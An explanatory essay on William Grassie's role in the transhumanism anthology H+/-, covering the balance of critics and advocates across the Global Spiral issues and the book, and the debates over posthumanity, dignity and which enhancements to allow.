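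## How did Grassie treat the two sides, and where did he stand himself?

Grassie's chapter on Kurzweil closes *H+/-*, which he and Hansell assembled largely from two issues of an online magazine. Critics of transhumanism wrote the first issue, and transhumanists wrote the second in reply.

### Two issues of *The Global Spiral*

A 2006 Metanexus grant to Arizona State University led to two years of lectures and, in April 2008, a two-day workshop. The speakers were Ihde, Peters, the literary critic Katherine Hayles, the sociologist of science Andrew Pickering and the cultural critic Jean-Pierre Dupuy. Metanexus published their papers that June in its magazine, *The Global Spiral*, with Tirosh-Samuelson as guest editor. In her introduction, she complained that transhumanists ridicule their critics and answer them with clever but thin arguments. She thought that the movement itself mattered little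 but that scholars should study the cultural forces behind it.

In *On "Engaging Transhumanism"*, Blackford (2008) objected that she had misdescribed the movement. He liked her first description of it as a cluster of possible futures, but said she soon wrote as if all transhumanists hoped to upload their minds, when they disagree passionately about whether uploading is possible and whether the person would survive it. She relied heavily on Simon Young's *Designer Evolution*, which Blackford said was unpopular with most transhumanists he knew. From Young she took the ideas that humanity is the peak of evolution and that radical environmentalism is misguided. Blackford answered that someone can support the genetic engineering of crops and still want to protect old forests. One reader of his blog suggested a petition asking the magazine to print a correction.

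By January 2009 Blackford was criticising the whole project. In *How to avoid a spiral of nonsense; or, the transhumanists strike back*, Blackford (2009) wrote that the organisers had spent large sums without inviting a single transhumanist to take part. He thought the authors had attacked "a parody of transhumanism" pieced together from a few works by Kurzweil (who does not call himself a transhumanist) and a few other people.

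The organisers have a partial defence in that scholars often study a movement from outside, and nobody expects a historian of Calvinism to share the platform with a Calvinist. But outsiders have to describe the movement's beliefs accurately. According to Žáčková, Pickering openly admitted that he did not know the transhumanist literature.

The designer Natasha Vita-More, a prominent transhumanist, contacted the magazine, and its editors agreed to publish a second special issue. She opened it with Metanexus' *Introduction to “H+: Transhumanism Answers Its Critics”*, in which she found it curious that the critics had not looked up and emailed the movement's pioneers, many of whom were still alive. She also objected to treating Julian Huxley as the movement's founder because, in her view, this hides the people who built it in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The issue appeared in February 2009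 with essays by ten authors, seven of whom IEET counted as members of its community in *Global Spiral Publishes Ten Defenses of Transhumanism* (2009).

Blackford gave the magazine's "editorship" credit for allowing the reply but did not name Grassie, so Grassie's part in the decision is unclear. In the book's introduction for Metanexus, Grassie and Hansell admit that the first issue was "uniformly critical" and that some transhumanists felt misrepresented. "Uniformly" is slightly too strong, because Tirosh-Samuelson had noted that some contributors were more critical than others, and Hayles gave transhumanists credit for asking valuable questions about where technology is taking the species.

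### How even is the balance in the book?

*H+/-* contains sixteen essays. It opens with Tirosh-Samuelson's critical history, followed by six essays by advocates, three pairs in which an advocate replies to a critic, and three more essays by critics. Grassie and Hansell explain that they partly reversed the magazine's order, so that most of the advocates now come before most of the critics. They kept nine of the ten replies and left out Amara Graps's essay on assisted reproduction. Grassie's own chapter had been in neither issue.

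By number of essays the advocates lead, nine to seven. The page numbers that Žáčková gives in her review produce a different result:

| Part of the book | Advocates | Critics |
|---|---|---|
| Critical history | none | 1 essay, 34 pages |
| Proponents | 6 essays, 65 pages | none |
| Point-counterpoint | 3 essays, 31 pages | 3 essays, 58 pages |
| Critical perspectives | none | 3 essays, 55 pages |
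| Total | 9 essays, 96 pages | 7 essays, 147 pages |

The critics have about 60% of the pages, and their essays are on average twice as long as the advocates'. Even if the history is counted as neutral, the critics have 113 pages to the advocates' 96. Some of the advocates' essays are also slight or were not written for the occasion. Žáčková describes the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey's three pages as closer to publicity than to an essay, because he invites readers to fund his research on ageing. Bostrom's contribution dates from 2005, three years before the workshop, so it cannot be a reply to the papers given there.

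The chance to reply probably matters more than length, and the advocates have the last word in every pair in the middle of the book. Ihde's exchange with More and Peters's with Blackford were fairly even, but the third, between Pickering and the transhumanist Michael LaTorra, was not. Pickering took the aim of transhumanism to be digital immortality through mind uploading, and according to Szymański's summary he regarded the spread of uploading as inevitable. LaTorra was more sceptical about uploading than his critic. He answered that consciousness cannot move from place to place as an object can, and that a computer loaded with someone's memories might only simulate being conscious. Žáčková sides with LaTorra, and adds that Pickering seems to share some of transhumanism's basic principles without realising it.

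The essays by Hayles, Dupuy and Grassie have no paired replies. Szymański notes that other contributors often refer to Hayles's essay, and Blackford's reply to Peters for Metanexus also refers to other papers from the 2008 issue. The lack of a paired reply matters most for Grassie's chapter, because he disputes Kurzweil's forecasts and Kurzweil is not a contributor. As editors, Grassie or Hansell could have asked for a response. Blackford had complained two years earlier about critics who mistook Kurzweil for the whole movement. Grassie avoids that mistake by writing about singularitarians, but the book still ends with criticism of the movement's boldest forecaster and no reply on his behalf.

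The reviewers were more generous. Žáčková thinks the editors made a coherent whole out of separately published pieces, and values the direct clash of opposing views in one volume. Szymański also praises the editors for letting both sides speak. Weakland (2011), in a blog review titled *H+/-*, says the book does "a wonderful job of presenting both sides", though the critics often attack positions that their opponents don't hold. This fits Blackford's complaint about the 2008 issue, since the editors reprinted most of that criticism along with the replies. *H+/-* gave the advocates a fair hearing, which the original project had not, but it did not give them equal standing.

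### An earlier argument for hearing many voices

Grassie had argued for combining opposed viewpoints long before he edited the book. *Donna Haraway's Metatheory of Science and Religion* (Grassie, 1996) examines two essays by Haraway, a biologist and feminist historian of science. Haraway argues that everyone sees the world from a particular position, and that people become more objective by admitting this and comparing what they see from different positions. Grassie illustrates the idea with the fable of the blind men who each touch a different part of an elephant. Each man's account is partial, but together their accounts describe the animal more accurately. Grassie concludes that the search for truth needs as many perspectives, disciplines and cultures as possible.

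The June 2008 issue failed by that standard because it did not include the people who knew transhumanism best. *H+/-* meets the standard much better. Its method is the same as the one in Grassie's old article, though it is unknown whether he had the article in mind when he edited the book.

He had also noticed a weakness in it. He was shocked to find the creationist Phillip Johnson using very similar arguments to promote a dogmatic Christianity. If every position offers a partial view, people still need a way to decide which views are better, but Grassie says only that some models fit a situation better than others. The introduction to *H+/-* has a similar gap. The editors ask a string of questions, including whether society should limit some sciences and whether it could, but promise "no final resolution". They hope instead to "humanize the transhumanists and transform the humanists in each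 of you".

The 1996 article also contains an early version of Grassie's later claim about posthumans. He writes that people are no longer *Homo sapiens* but have become "*Homo cyborg*", a mixture of organism and machine. He is summarising Haraway, whose cyborg was a deliberately ironic political myth, so the line is poor evidence of his own view. He speaks for himself in a postscript, where he describes "a moment of evolutionary transition of enormous proportion". Like Kurzweil, he supports this idea with exponential growth, but he meant growth in population and consumption, which he saw as threatening to overwhelm the planet. He declined to predict how the crisis would end.

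### Human nature and the Yale talk

The online version of the introduction to *H+/-* names no author, but the writers say "we" when they explain how they assembled the book, so it is best read as a joint statement by Grassie and Hansell. Nobody can tell which of them wrote a particular sentence.

They reach their boldest claim, that a fixed human nature can no longer support dignity and rights, too quickly. They say only what will happen *if* change continues and speeds up, then in the next sentence treat the old idea of human nature as already obsolete. In its first year, the project that Metanexus funded had also heard evidence on the other side from the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who argued that human nature is largely fixed because evolution shaped the mind over a very long time to perform specific tasks. Cosmides and Tooby could be right about people today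 even if engineers change people later. Blackford sees no conflict between transhumanism and an evolved human nature, since someone can believe that such a nature exists and still hope to alter it.

The editors are more cautious about ideology and only ask whether each camp's ideas are dangerous. Unlike Fukuyama, they ask this about both camps.

At Yale, Grassie gave his own view. He told the audience that "resistance is futile," the catchphrase of the Borg, the cyborg villains of *Star Trek*, then said that people already live in a post-human world. According to Yale Daily News, he thought that people who see themselves as posthuman can stop waiting for a future stage of evolution and look more critically at the present. He said people should still invest in the future.

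The student reporter adds that Grassie wanted them to invest in "a vision guided by a deity". Those are the reporter's words, and Grassie may have said something subtler, but a religious remark would not have been out of character. In the 1996 article he wrote that the Divine is as real as the elephant, but people are "functionally blind". A God whom people perceive so dimly might give them hope and a reason for humility, but would not tell them whether to edit an embryo's genes.

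### Is everyone already posthuman?

The claim that people are already posthuman seems to contradict transhumanism mostly because it uses "posthuman" in a different sense. Transhumanists reserve the word for beings far more capable than present humans, so nobody alive today qualifies. Commenting on Ihde's essay for IEET, Blackford said he knew of no transhumanist who believed posthumans already exist.

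Grassie must mean something weaker, perhaps that technology has already changed what people are. That has been true for a very long time. In her chapter of *H+/-*, Tirosh-Samuelson says that all of us are "already augmented beings" and lists agriculture, writing, antibiotics and computers among the causes. If those are enough to make someone posthuman, then the first farmers were posthuman, and so was almost everyone in recorded history. The word would apply equally to a person who takes antibiotics and one who lives for five hundred years.

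Hayles had made the same claim in her book *How We Became Posthuman* (1999) but used it differently. In a passage that Weiss quotes in *Posthuman Pleasures*, she says that posthumanity is already here and that the question is "what kind of posthumans we will be". For her, the claim leads directly to a choice between better and worse technological futures.

Agreeing that technology has already remade us doesn't settle whether this is good. First Things' *Transhumanists and “Human Dignity”* quotes Bostrom as saying that human nature is "partially human-made, and improvable", which he takes as support for going further. BioEdge's *Are we already living in a transhumanist reality?* describes the views of the columnist Mary Harrington, who also thinks we live in a transhumanist society, because we rely on technology for basic needs, but considers the experience entirely negative.

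It does weaken one bioconservative argument. If technology has always changed people, no single step separates the natural human from the artificial one, so opponents cannot object to an enhancement merely because it crosses that line. But Fukuyama's worry about equality still applies. If a small group became ten times as intelligent as everyone else, the others would have reason to fear for their rights, even if everyone already counted as posthuman.

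### Which enhancements should people allow?

Grassie's other main theme at Yale was that nobody can foresee the future of the species, but this gives little help with particular decisions. A doctor who doubts that the Singularity will arrive in 2045 still has to decide whether to prescribe a drug that improves a healthy student's memory. In his comments on Ihde, Blackford agrees that people should distrust detailed predictions, especially those with short timelines, but says this doesn't justify forbidding attempts at enhancement.

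Uncertainty can support a rule when combined with a judgement about risk. One sensible rule is to prefer changes that people can undo. A student can stop taking a drug, but a child born with an altered gene cannot undo the change and may pass it on. This rule would suit Grassie's outlook, but he does not propose it in the introduction or in the report of his talk.

Mark Walker, one of the advocates in *H+/-*, starts from much the same uncertainty but reaches a far more radical conclusion. In Žáčková's summary, Walker argues that nobody can estimate whether creating posthumans would turn out well or badly. He still recommends it as the best protection against human extinction, because individuals are already beginning to experiment with genetic engineering without any control, and technology develops much faster than the policies that should govern it. He expects posthumans to manage the danger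 better than we can. Szymański reports that Walker compares such experiments to Russian roulette but thinks standing still is riskier.

An obvious weakness in Walker's argument is that if nobody can estimate how posthumans would behave, nobody can be confident that they would reduce the danger. But he does consider what happens if people wait, which Grassie's doubts leave out. Caution is safer only if the risks of delay are smaller than the risks of acting, and a general warning about prediction cannot show that they are.

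Bostrom (2005) offers a more definite policy. *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* describes transhumanists as people who want enhancement technologies to be widely available, with individuals broadly free to decide which ones to use on themselves. Bostrom also has an answer to the editors' question about what could support moral judgements if human nature is not fixed. In the passage that First Things quotes, he says that dignity depends on what we are and what we could become, not on our ancestry or how we came to exist. A posthuman could therefore have dignity just as a human does.

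This avoids Fukuyama's reliance on a shared human essence, but if dignity depends on what someone is, a being with much greater abilities might claim more of it. To avoid this, Bostrom would need to say that everyone above some threshold has the same dignity. Grassie and Hansell see that morality needs a new foundation once human nature is no longer fixed, but unlike Bostrom, they do not propose one.

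Hayles's position is closer to Grassie's. In Metanexus' *H-: Wrestling with Transhumanism*, she compares transhumanism to "an obsessive and very neurotic lover" whom she has repeatedly tried to leave. She objects that believers in uploading treat the mind as information that could exist apart from a body, and criticises transhumanists generally for ignoring the social and economic setting of the technologies they promote. But according to Szymański, she thinks people should use those technologies while taking the consequences into account.

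Her approach gives people something specific to examine. Szymański reports that she faults Bostrom for wanting to make very long lives available to everyone without considering overpopulation or access to resources. If a treatment doubled the human lifespan and birth rates stayed the same, the population would eventually be about twice what it would otherwise have been. Governments could start working out how to feed and house the larger population without knowing whether the treatment would arrive in 2045 or 2145.
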